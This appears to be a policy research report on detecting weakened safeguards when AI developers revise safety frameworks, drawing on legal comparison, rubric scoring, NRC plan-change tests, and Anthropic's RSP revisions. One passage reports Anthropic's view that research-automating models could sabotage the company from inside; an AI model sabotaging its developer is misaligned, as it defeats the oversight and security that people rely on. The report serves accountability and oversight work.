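A screener can compare the old and new versions of a framework as if they were the laws of two states, using the stricter version of each requirement as the high water mark. Suppose the old version requires the company to get two officers' approval for each copy of the weights and keep access logs for 90 days, while the new version requires one officer's approval but a year of logs. The high water mark is two officers and a year of logs. The new version falls short on approvals, so the company has reduced that safeguard. The longer logs don't offset the reduction, because the screener compares each requirement separately.

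In Gordon and Breaux's case studies, water marking reduced the combined number of requirements by 76% across the data breach laws of eight jurisdictions, but by only 15% across the medical record laws of four. The larger reduction may reflect greater overlap between the data breach laws or simply the larger number of jurisdictions. These percentages do not measure how often lawyers would agree on which requirement was stricter.

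The method also reveals conflicts, where neither requirement is stricter than the other. If one rule requires a developer to keep users' conversations for a year to investigate misuse, and another requires it to delete them after a month to protect them from theft, the developer cannot follow both. A screener should record a change from one rule to the other as a trade-off. Vague wording has to be interpreted before it can be compared. To judge whether notice "without unreasonable delay" is stricter than notice within 30 days, a screener must first decide what delay is reasonable.

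### Scoring frameworks before and after a revision

A screener could score both versions against a fixed list of criteria instead of comparing their commitments directly. In a study at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve companies on 65 criteria, using a seven-level scale from 0% if the framework did not mention a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". They weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

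On some criteria, a company could earn a full score on the rubric in different ways, such as by testing its models rigorously itself or by having outsiders do so. Each score comes with a quotation and a reason, so readers who disagree with it can see why.

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, which allowed Stelling and colleagues to score the changes. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Here and in the other changes that they describe, the scores fell:

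| Revision | Change | Criteria on which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Dropped the commitment to outside testing of safeguards | Outside verification of deployment measures, outside repetition of tests, external auditors |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "we may notify" | Outside verification, external auditors, escalation of incidents, information sharing |
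| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Replaced a list of evidence to monitor after release with "post-market monitoring", and made updates to safety cases optional | Monitoring whether safeguards still work |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Made capability thresholds less precise and allowed comparisons with rivals | Risk tolerance and, for the vaguer thresholds, threshold definition |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Stopped naming its governance councils | Advice and challenge to management |

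Zhu also recorded xAI's change on outside testing as a weakening, but matched the old commitment to a different sentence in the August text. Zhu treated the sentence about unredacted publications as a separate commitment about disclosure. The finding is more convincing because both methods showed a weakening even though they matched the old commitment to different sentences.

Stelling and colleagues identify the criteria on which each company lost marks, but their comparison does not give the score before and after each change. The overall score would be a poor guide to whether a company had weakened a particular safeguard. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a fall from 50% to 10% on one of them would lower the total by only 0.6 percentage points. A company could therefore remove an important safeguard and recover the lost marks by describing its board committees in more detail.

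A score can also be high after a commitment has weakened. Version 3.0 of Google's framework still earned 50% for monitoring whether safeguards work, and Stelling and colleagues called it the most explicit framework on this point. They based that score on the sentence saying that Google "may" update its safety cases and mitigations. This wording compared well with competitors' wording but was weaker than Google's earlier wording.

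Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. If METR's imaginary developer raised its hacking threshold from eight-hour challenges to forty-hour ones, its score might not change, because the threshold would still be clear and measurable, but many more models would no longer require the safeguards.

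Zhu considered such a rubric but rejected it because it measures the level of a framework rather than how an individual commitment changed, and because it does not count changes to commitments outside its criteria. For example, if a company stopped requiring identity checks for customers who fine-tune its models, and no criterion covered that practice, the score would stay the same. A screener who traced each commitment from the old text to the new one would find the deletion.

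The choice of criteria also affects comparisons between companies. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their focus on explicit commitments in the frameworks, since other assessments also consider evidence such as published safety research.

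Rubrics are still useful for questions that tracing commitments can't answer. Tracing shows that a developer dropped a promise, but not whether the promise was unusual or whether competitors still make it. A rubric based on practice in other industries can also reveal a safeguard missing from both versions, which tracing can't. Anyone citing a score should state which version it describes, as Zhu recommends. The xAI text that Stelling and colleagues scored at 16%, for example, has since been replaced twice.

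## How US nuclear regulation tests plan changes for reduced effectiveness

Companies that run nuclear reactors in the United States also rewrite their safety plans, and federal rules set out how they must judge whether a rewrite lowers protection. An operator may change certain plans on its own if protection stays the same or improves. Otherwise, it must first get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC first adopted rules for changing emergency plans in 1980 and revised them in 2011.

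### Three tests in one regulation

The tests are in section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations. Most paragraphs of that section are conditions of every reactor's operating licence (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Each test covers a different kind of plan and protects something slightly different.

| Paragraph | Plan | Change that needs approval first | What the test protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (q) | Emergency plan | One that reduces the operator's "capability to perform an emergency planning function" | A function, such as warning the authorities in time |
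| (p) | Plans for physical security, cyber security and guard training | One that would "decrease the safeguards effectiveness" of the plan | The effectiveness of the plan |
| (a) | Quality assurance programme, which covers checks on design, parts and workmanship | One that would "reduce the commitments" the NRC accepted | The commitments themselves |

Suppose an AI developer replaced its two-officer rule with one officer and blocking software, and had to pass all three tests. The emergency-plan test would require it to show that it could still stop an unauthorised copy as well as before, and the software might help it do so. Because the security test covers the whole plan, the developer might also point to a stronger measure elsewhere in it. Under the quality assurance test, removing the second officer would probably be enough to require approval, because the developer had committed to two.

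Similarly, Zhu points out that the undefined term "material modification" in California's SB 53 applies to a framework as a whole, whereas Zhu's own definition of a material change applies to each commitment. A developer that deleted one safeguard and added another could argue that the framework as a whole had not materially changed, but could not argue this about the deleted commitment.

The security test is the least precise of the three. The NRC has proposed adding definitions of "change" and "decrease in safeguards effectiveness" to section 50.54, as part of a rule on plants that are closing down. The emergency-plan test has had definitions since 2011, along with detailed guidance.

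### How an operator tests a change to its emergency plan

*Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2011) announced the NRC's first guidance on the revised test, Regulatory Guide 1.219. A draft revision, *Guidance on Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2015), describes the method at length. The draft was open for public comment and was not yet a final NRC position. Operators may use other methods that satisfy the regulation. The draft's method has roughly six steps.

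1. **Establish that the plan is changing.** Any modification, addition or removal counts. Taking equipment out of service for maintenance does not, provided that the operator leaves the wording of the plan alone.
2. **Find out why the affected commitments are there.** The operator looks through its licence, past NRC evaluations, inspection findings and even testimony from licensing hearings.
3. **Check the new plan against the regulations.** These comprise sixteen broad planning standards and a more detailed appendix.
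4. **Compare the new plan with the one the NRC approved.** The operator asks whether it would be less able to perform any emergency planning function.
5. **Choose the route.** If the new plan would break a regulation, the operator needs an exemption. If it would comply but be less effective, the operator needs a licence amendment. If neither problem arises, the operator can go ahead.
6. **Record and report.** The operator keeps its analysis and sends the NRC a report with a summary within 30 days of putting the change into effect.

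The fourth step has only two possible answers. The NRC's draft rules out degrees of reduction, so an operator can't call a reduction "minor" and proceed. The operator also can't argue that a serious accident is unlikely, because emergency planning is meant to work however likely an accident is. The NRC pays particular attention to delays. An operator could need approval to add ten minutes to the time off-duty staff have to reach the plant, or to change when that time starts.

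If an operator moves the details of a method from the emergency plan to a lower-level procedure or a control room wall chart, the test still applies to those details. A later edit to the wall chart can therefore need NRC approval.

Small changes can add up, so the NRC tells operators to compare the plan with the last version it approved as well as with their own later edits. The permitted-conduct test does not have this problem. If no version permits anything that the previous one forbade, the last version can't permit anything that the first forbade:

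if C(v3) ⊆ C(v2) and C(v2) ⊆ C(v1), then C(v3) ⊆ C(v1)

Judgments about effectiveness do not chain together in this way. Suppose experts place three successive versions of an AI developer's security controls at RAND levels 3 to 4, 2 to 3, and 1 to 2. Each range touches the next, so neither revision alone clearly reduces security. But the first version was at least level 3 and the last is at most level 2, so security has certainly fallen, and a screener who compared only consecutive versions would not report it.

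### Two changes to fire protection

In one of the draft's two firefighting examples, the approved plan describes a fire department inside the plant's protected area, with qualified firefighters on duty around the clock. The operator wants to replace it with a brigade of shift workers who also have other jobs, backed up by a fire department farther away. The operator finds in its analysis that firefighting would start later than under the approved plan. Because this delay is a reduction in effectiveness, the operator must ask the NRC before making the change.

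In the other example, an operator wants to remove two positions that support the fire brigade on each shift. It repeats its staffing analysis and finds that the remaining staff could still perform every function the plan assigns. The plan also still meets the regulations, so the operator can make the change without approval.

Under the permitted-conduct test, the change to those two positions would instead be a reduction, because the old plan forbade running a shift without them and the new plan allows it. The NRC's test lets the operator drop a named resource if it can show that the work will still get done. Other changes that would generally pass include installing digital displays so that no one has to update a status board, and using a messaging system that needs fewer people to pass on information. A developer would want the same kind of credit for replacing an officer with better software.

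The credit depends on evidence. The operator in the second example could not rely on the separate fire protection rule that allowed it to shrink the brigade, because that rule serves a different purpose. The operator had to analyse the staffing needed in an emergency, and the analysis would have been invalid if it had left out accidents that can happen only while a reactor is running.

Looking at functions can also reveal harm in a change that would seem stricter on a simple count of requirements. The NRC imagines an operator that starts recommending evacuation for everyone within five miles, regardless of wind direction. More people would leave, but those upwind would face the dangers of evacuation without avoiding any radiation.

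### Job titles and Google DeepMind's councils

The quality assurance rule protects commitments directly, which could make even trivial rewording a matter for the regulator. To prevent this, the rule exempts spelling corrections, clarifications and other editorial changes, and then lists six more kinds of change that do not count as reductions:

- adopting a newer quality standard that the NRC has approved
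- using an alternative or exception that the NRC has already approved, if its reasons for doing so also apply to this plant
- replacing specific job titles with generic ones that make the function of the position clear, with added description where necessary
- replacing detailed organisation charts with generic charts or descriptive text
- deleting text that repeats guides or standards the operator is already committed to follow
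- reorganising staff, provided that those responsible for quality keep enough authority and enough independence from cost and schedule pressure

Most of these exemptions apply only if the change preserves what the old wording achieved. For example, an operator can delete duplicated text only because another document still binds it to the same requirement. Similarly, the NRC generally lets operators rename a position in an emergency plan without approval if its authority, responsibilities, required competence and relationships to other positions stay the same.

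Google DeepMind made this type of change when it replaced its three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Zhu counted the change as a weakening, but it was not one under the permitted-conduct test.

The nuclear rule would focus on how clearly the new phrase describes the body's job. "Senior manager responsible for reactor engineering" could safely replace a specific title because it identifies who does what. "Appropriate governance function" is much less informative, since it could describe a committee of safety specialists who can block a release or one product executive who wants the release to go ahead. Google would therefore have trouble using the exemption for generic titles based on that phrase alone.

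The old wording wasn't a firm guarantee either, because a council's name doesn't establish that the group is independent or can reject a plan. The name only suggests a standing group with some defined purpose and lets outsiders ask who sits on it. Google could have dropped the names and still improved the commitment by writing that a group separate from the product team must approve the plan and can stop a release. A screener should record the loss of the names as a loss of information about who decides, and check whether other text defines the decision-maker's authority before calling the change a weaker safeguard.

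### The old plan or the legal minimum

Operators sometimes promise more than the regulations require. Suppose NRC guidance calls for ten emergency workers on each shift, and an operator wants to change its approved plan from twelve to eleven. Eleven still exceeds the guidance, but the operator must show that having one fewer worker than the approved plan promised would not make the plan less effective.

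In the 2015 draft, the NRC uses the old plan as the baseline and rejects any argument that the old plan had spare "margin". Whether an operator can cut its promised twelve workers to eleven depends on why it promised twelve. If it was simply being cautious, it may be able to show that eleven workers can do everything the plan requires, but it must also check that the extra workers have not become necessary since. If the plant is remote and reinforcements take a long time to arrive, the extra workers were making up for that delay, and losing one would probably be a reduction in effectiveness for as long as the plant stays remote.

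The NRC revised its guide partly because operators had used the wrong baseline. Four reactors at three sites closed permanently in 2013, and some of their operators assumed that the closures had automatically changed what their emergency plans had to cover. They removed commitments they considered no longer necessary, then compared their new plans with the reduced list. The NRC calls this inappropriate because a closed plant can still have an emergency, such as a fire in its spent fuel pool. Its *Regulatory Analysis Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1324* mentions enforcement actions over improper changes at closed plants.

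*Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, a 2018 document in the NRC's files, proposes the opposite baseline. It is a marked-up copy of the emergency-plan rule that deletes the "reduction in effectiveness" test. An operator could make any change that kept its plan in compliance with the regulations because, according to a note in the markup, the operator "owns and manages 'the margin' above compliance". The document names no author, and its presence in the NRC's files does not make it the agency's position.

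Under the markup, operators would still have had to maintain an effective plan, keep their records for the life of the plant, and report each change within 30 days. The NRC could then have objected, but a change would have counted as accepted if it had not objected within 180 days. The main difference is that a weaker plan could have been in use before anyone at the NRC looked at it.

One can reasonably argue for using the legal minimum as the baseline. If every promise beyond that minimum becomes difficult to withdraw, a cautious company has a reason to promise only what the law requires. The NRC also accepts that a less effective plan may still protect the public adequately, and it can approve a proposed reduction on that basis after reviewing it.

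The weakness of this case is that the minimum may be too vague to measure against. The NRC wrote its planning standards broadly so that they would suit very different sites. One requires "adequate staffing" at all times, which is a reasonableness standard. The figure of twelve workers appears only in the operator's plan. If the NRC ignored that figure and asked only whether eleven workers were adequate, it would have to decide without reference to what it had already approved.

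Choosing a baseline is easier for AI frameworks in California for now, because SB 53 sets no minimum for safeguards and a revision can only be compared with the old text. If the state adopts minimum standards, developers will probably argue that a revision that still meets them has not reduced anything *required*. A screener could respond by comparing the revision with both the old text and the state's standards, since a framework can fall below its own earlier promises and still satisfy the law.

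### Proposed changes in 2026

The NRC now proposes to test some plan changes only against the legal minimum. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, and on 1 July 2026 the agency published a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Operators would check for reduced effectiveness only when a change involved "risk-significant" planning standards. Those standards cover classifying an emergency, notifying others, assessing the release and choosing protective actions, together with adequate staffing and facilities. For other changes, the operator would only have to show that the plan still met the regulations.

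Staffing remains on the protected list, so an operator that replaced its full-time fire department would probably still have to run the older test. Drills, training and public information are not on the list, so an operator that had promised more drills than the regulations require could apparently cut back to the required number without approval.

This compromise focuses scrutiny on the functions that matter most in an accident, which is sensible if the agency has identified them correctly. But it also lets an operator remove extra protection in other areas without showing that the protection was unnecessary. For example, a remote plant might have promised additional training for a reason that the general regulations do not mention.

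The same proposal would end the requirement that people with no direct responsibility for the emergency programme review all of its elements. The NRC considers these reviews redundant because its own oversight has developed since it introduced them. The proposal would also offer some applicants optional quality assurance criteria that are stricter for equipment that matters more to safety.

In June 2026, the NRC proposed replacing many prescriptive security requirements with performance-based ones aimed at "credible risks". The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that has long criticised the agency, objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorist attacks. Replacing specific measures with required outcomes is a familiar change, but here a government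 agency would judge whether a plant had achieved those outcomes.

None of this appears to have altered the three tests yet. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman hoped the commission would review a final version of the July rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, gHale (2026) reported in late October that the first major reactor rule the agency completed under the president's order covers a different subject and lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration projects.

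### What AI screeners can borrow

Several parts of the method would work for AI frameworks with little change. A screener can keep checking text after it moves to another document, and can compare each new version with an older reference version as well as the previous one. The screener can also ask why a safeguard was in the framework. A developer might require two officers because it wants to be careful, or because its access logs are unreliable, and dropping the second officer is more worrying if the logs are unreliable. AI developers rarely publish such reasons, but when they do, the screener should read them before accepting a substitute safeguard.

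The NRC's use of the word "reduction" is also worth copying. When an operator finds that a change would reduce effectiveness, the NRC must review the change before it takes effect, but the operator has not admitted to endangering anyone. The NRC may then decide that there was no reduction, that there was one but the plan is still adequate, or that the change is unacceptable. A screener's report on an AI framework could likewise be treated as a reason to ask the developer for a justification. This would weaken the objection that the permitted-conduct test is too strict, since after a false alarm the developer would have to explain the change but would not be found at fault.

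California's SB 53 does not require approval for a reduction in safeguards. Even for the most serious revisions, a developer only has to publish the modified framework and its justification within 30 days. Nuclear regulation reserves a similar reporting process for changes that do not reduce a plan's effectiveness.

AI frameworks also have a weaker baseline. A nuclear operator compares a new emergency plan with one that the NRC has already found good enough to license a reactor. No regulator approved the first versions of the AI frameworks, and some of their requirements were poor, such as xAI's limit on dishonesty. Finding that a new version is no weaker than the old one therefore does not show that either is adequate.

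The functions that the nuclear test protects also come from outside the company. Specialists from the industry and the NRC derived them from the sixteen planning standards, and the guide lists them with examples. A screener of AI frameworks has to decide what a safeguard was for, unless the text pairs each control with an objective, as the payment-card standard does. In the two-officer example, whether the blocking software passes depends on whether the screener decides the rule was meant to guard against conspirators.

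Evidence is the hardest part of the NRC's test to apply to AI safety frameworks. An operator that removes two positions has its own staffing analysis, and the NRC can inspect the plant, examine the analysis and take enforcement action if it was wrong. If the agency loses confidence in a plant's emergency preparations and the operator does not fix the problem within four months, the agency must decide whether to shut the plant down or take some other action. An outside screener of an AI framework has only the old and new texts. The screener can establish that a developer may now copy its weights with one officer's approval, but would need the company's internal test results to know whether the software makes up for the loss of the second officer's approval. Until the developer publishes those results or shows them to an independent assessor, the screener can report the lost requirement and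 the claimed substitute, but can't treat the substitute as equivalent.

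## One security standard followed through Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. ASL-3 has a deployment standard and a security standard. The security standard is a good test of the method because Anthropic has changed it in several ways. Anthropic replaced the standard's list of measures with a required outcome, narrowed that outcome by editing a footnote, and then rewrote the policy around a promise to keep its existing protections.

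### Version 1.0 to 2.0: from listed measures to named attackers

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed to harden its security against non-state attackers, with some defence against states, and committed to a list of measures. Version 2.0 replaced that list in October 2024 with a requirement that Anthropic show it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out the company. It excludes states that target Anthropic in particular and about ten private groups with state-level resources. The text of the standard is the same in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), apart from one footnote.

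| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Insider-threat programme should "require multi-party controls" | No counterpart | Removed |
| Queries to the model | Limits "must be placed" on the number per login | No counterpart | Removed |
| Access to weights | Through managed interfaces, without direct downloads | Anthropic "expects" to minimise and monitor access | Weakened |
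| Traps for intruders | "Effective honeypots" | "Laying traps for potential attackers" | Retained |
| Security staff | Funding for "substantial capacity" | Roughly 5–10% of employees expected | More precise |
| Checks on the programme | An in-house team that attacks the company's own systems | Plans for audits, expected to include independent testing | Mixed |

The multi-party controls were a real version of the invented two-officer rule. Under version 2.0, one manager acting alone could grant access to the weights if Anthropic judged the weights highly protected by other means. The query limit is an even clearer example because version 1.0 used "must" for it. Anthropic could now let one login send unlimited queries, which makes it easier to copy a model by training another on its answers. This is a reduction by the permitted-conduct test, with high confidence.

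Version 2.0 also changed the trigger for the standard. Version 1.0 required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks meant to show early signs of self-replication, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation but does not by itself require the safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could greatly advance AI research. Together, these changes exempted some models that would have needed the security standard and extended it to some others.

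Anthropic dropped the list because it wanted to adapt its safeguards as its understanding of the risks improved. Critics objected that the new standard described security themes instead of commitments that anyone could check, and that the public would have to trust the company. Others replied that version 2.0 was more precise about the most important things, namely which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop and how it should validate its defences. One early critic later agreed, reasoning that nobody yet knew which measures would matter most, but thought that a strong version would need outside auditors.

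Both sides are partly right, because the text became more precise about the goal and less precise about the means. The two versions set roughly the same target, the third of five levels on RAND's scale of attackers. It is not possible to tell whether the minimum fell below that level, because Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has met the standard. The staffing figure is little help, because Anthropic had already reported in May 2024 that around 8% of its employees worked in security-related areas, so it could meet the expectation without raising that share.

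### The list of planned controls

On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published 17 security controls that it planned to use at ASL-3, many of which were already in place. The list is more detailed than version 1.0 in several respects. To access model weights, a person would need a hardware authentication device, a justification and an employee's approval. Other entries include fake model weights as bait for intruders, office searches for hidden surveillance equipment, and software that lets staff computers run only approved programs.

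Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding". A screener who found multi-party approval in the list could record it as relocated, but the required minimum would still have fallen, because Anthropic could drop the approval step without breaking its policy.

In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised to publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had *implemented* after RAND released its report on securing model weights, which came out in May 2024. The October list arguably came close to keeping the promise, since it gave outsiders much of the detail, but it mixed existing measures with plans. The list doesn't restore the lost requirements, but it is good evidence of what Anthropic intended to do, and a later screener can compare it with what Anthropic did.

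### Version 2.1 to 2.2: which insiders count

The changelog for version 2.1, from March 2025, records no change to the ASL-3 security standard. The revision added a threshold for models that could help a state weapons programme. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Dropping the commitment weakened the framework's requirements on testing, so it belongs in a separate record from changes to security.

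Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed the footnote attached to "internal employees".

| | Before | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| People outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All state-compromised insiders, and all "sophisticated" insiders |

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A new engineer who can request time on such a system is therefore a sophisticated insider, and an experienced hacker on staff without that access is a basic one. The definitions also overlap, since an employee who has no access but could request it fits both.

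In the October 2024 list, Anthropic planned to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access, which is good security practice. Under the new footnote, however, the standard did not cover any employee who could request temporary access.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and gave its reasons in the changelog. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft of the model's weights. It judged that employees did not significantly affect this risk because relatively few of them could steal the weights. For models that automate research, it saw the main danger as sabotage by the AI system itself inside the company, which generally does not depend on theft.

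The argument about weapons has a gap, because the number of possible thieves affects how likely a theft is but has little effect on how much harm would follow. One employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give large numbers of people a model without safeguards.

On 22 May 2025, eight days after the revision took effect, Anthropic announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. He doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders did not know how many employees had access to "systems that process model weights" or what the phrase covered. If it covered most ways of working directly with a model, the exclusion might apply to a large share of the technical staff. He also pointed out that criminals commonly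 break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't protect against its own staff may not be able to stop criminal groups that use this method.

This last objection is strong but incomplete. The standard still required protection against criminal gangs, and some controls that stop someone who hijacks an employee's account would also stop a theft by that employee. A limit on how fast data can leave the servers works against both, but a hardware key stops only the hijacker, since the employee has the key. Anthropic could therefore have met the rest of the standard and still been vulnerable to theft by an engineer.

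The change to the footnote is a reduction, with high confidence, even if it is called minor. Suppose that half of a developer's engineers can request access to the relevant systems, and that nothing would stop one of them from copying the weights and selling them. The new footnote allows this, although the old one ruled it out because the developer would not have mitigated "most insider risk" and a thief who acts for money is not state-compromised.

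The size of the reduction at Anthropic can't be determined from the text. These facts about May 2025 would largely settle it:

- how many employees had persistent access, and how many could request temporary access
- whether "systems that process model weights" meant a few dedicated servers or every machine on which researchers ran a model
- whether the access allowed someone to copy the weights out, or only to run the model
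- whether a second person had to approve each request

In a company of 1,000 people, "minor" would be a fair description if 20 had access to the weights and none could copy them alone, but not if 500 had access and any of them could. An outside auditor could report these figures as ranges without helping thieves much.

The dates can't establish Anthropic's motive. A company about to certify its security has good reason to read its own standard closely, and it would revise the text at about the same time whether it found a requirement it thought was mistaken or one it couldn't meet. Anthropic did disclose the change properly. It published a redline, and its changelog states both the old exclusion and the new one, so a reader could tell whether the requirement had been loosened or tightened without comparing the two versions.

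### Version 2.2 to 3.0: company plans and industry recommendations

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists safeguards for each dangerous capability in a two-column table. One column has the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other has recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic supports but "cannot commit to following" on its own.

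| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Security of ASL-3 models | High protection against the named attackers | "Maintain or improve on" existing ASL-3 protections |
| If Anthropic can't secure a model | Equivalent interim measures or, failing that, deletion of the weights | No counterpart |
| Training equally or more capable models | Pause until the ASL-3 security standard is in place | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
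| Security audits | Plans to audit the programme and report to management | No counterpart |
| Models that double the pace of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Roughly RAND's fourth level, as an industry recommendation |

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective-action problem. Total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses to build better safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

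This is a serious argument about pausing, but version 2.2 already had a clause for this situation. Anthropic could lower its own requirements if a rival had reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Version 3.0 removed the need to wait for such a rival. The argument also explains some changes better than others, because a pause can make a company lose its lead, whereas an audit of its security programme takes money and staff time but need not slow it down much.

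GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy required safeguards for each level of capability. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. The largest reduction in version 3.0 is the loss of that general commitment to pause. The new version requires a delay only for models that can dramatically accelerate research, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. GovAI also notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the wording has some importance beyond one company.

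Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher, concluding that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models because the company promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. This goes too far for ASL-3 security if the company's column is read literally, since Anthropic writes there that specifics may change but that it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time".

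### How firm is "maintain or improve"?

Taken alone, that sentence might be stricter than the old standard. It holds Anthropic to what it was doing in February 2026, which may have been more than version 2.2 required. If the company had by then installed controls that would stop a spy agency, it could not go back to controls that would stop only criminals.

Two other passages weaken the promise. A footnote says that the column summarises commitments made elsewhere and should not be read as adding any. The other passage is in the section on Risk Reports, the regular assessments introduced in version 3.0. There, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with what it has reported *or* to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". For lasting changes, it says only that it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure they do not significantly increase the risk. On this reading, Anthropic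 could drop a control, disclose the change in the next report and still comply.

An outsider also cannot easily check the starting point, because the column mentions "a number of noteworthy security controls" without naming them. The public has to look for them in the reports. The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, has a section on notable security controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August covers the security of model weights among the measures for blocking misaligned AI systems.

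We therefore cannot determine whether this revision raised or lowered the required strength of ASL-3 security, because we do not know how strong the protections were in February 2026 or which of the two passages prevails.

The triggers are narrower in version 3.0 than in version 2.2. Under version 2.2, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic needed ASL-3 security even if it was no help with weapons. Version 3.0 has no security standard for that case. The weapons threshold, which had covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, now covers only chemical and biological ones. This may affect few models in practice, since a model that can help with a biological weapon still needs the protections.

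Anthropic also weakened its security requirement for the most capable models. Versions 2.2 and 3.0 both describe models that could fit two years of AI progress into one. Under version 2.2, such a model needed, at minimum, security against theft by states. In version 3.0, that became a recommendation to the industry, while Anthropic itself planned to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and report on the results. These plans could lead to better security than the old requirement, but they do not oblige Anthropic to have it in place when such a model arrives.

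### Deletion and audits

Anthropic committed to deleting weights only as a last resort. If it could not meet the ASL-3 security standard immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a single-purpose, isolated network. If those measures also failed, it would delete the weights. Anthropic expected this to be rare.

Version 3.0 has no such rule, so Anthropic may now keep a model it knows it can't protect. This is a reduction, with high confidence, and the easiest change in the series to judge. Its practical effect may be small, because an isolated network is nearly always available. Still, the threat of deletion gave Anthropic a strong reason to have its security ready before training a dangerous model.

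The change to audits is harder to classify because the old commitment was itself modest. Anthropic had to "develop plans" for audits, and it only expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessment, sampling of its controls and tests by renowned outside hackers. Version 3.0 keeps a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures, but the review explicitly excludes substantive results, so it would not test whether a thief could get in.

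Anthropic writes that it deals with legal requirements beyond the policy in separate documents, so its compliance document for such laws is the natural place to look for the audits. If that document requires them in equally strong words, the commitment has only moved and the minimum is the same. If it binds Anthropic only while a particular law applies, or only as far as the law demands, the minimum has fallen. The rewritten policy does not identify where the audits are now required, and Anthropic has withdrawn earlier versions of the compliance document, which makes the commitment harder to trace there. The right entry is therefore "removed from the policy, overall effect cannot be determined".

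### What version 3.0 added

The rewrite also introduced a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must describe its security measures and discuss how well they work, explain noteworthy changes since the last report, and say whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. If a report has significant redactions and covers a model that can dramatically accelerate research, an outside reviewer must examine it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic published summaries of its safeguards when it deployed a model, but did not have to report this regularly on all of its models together.

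The company must also maintain a public roadmap. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. But the goals are not "hard commitments", and they can disappear from the current page. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that in October the company removed the goal of building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, after completing it. In April, it had replaced another completed goal, launching ambitious security projects, with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. A comparison of roadmaps would flag both as deletions, so a screener needs the archive to tell whether Anthropic met a goal or retreated from it.

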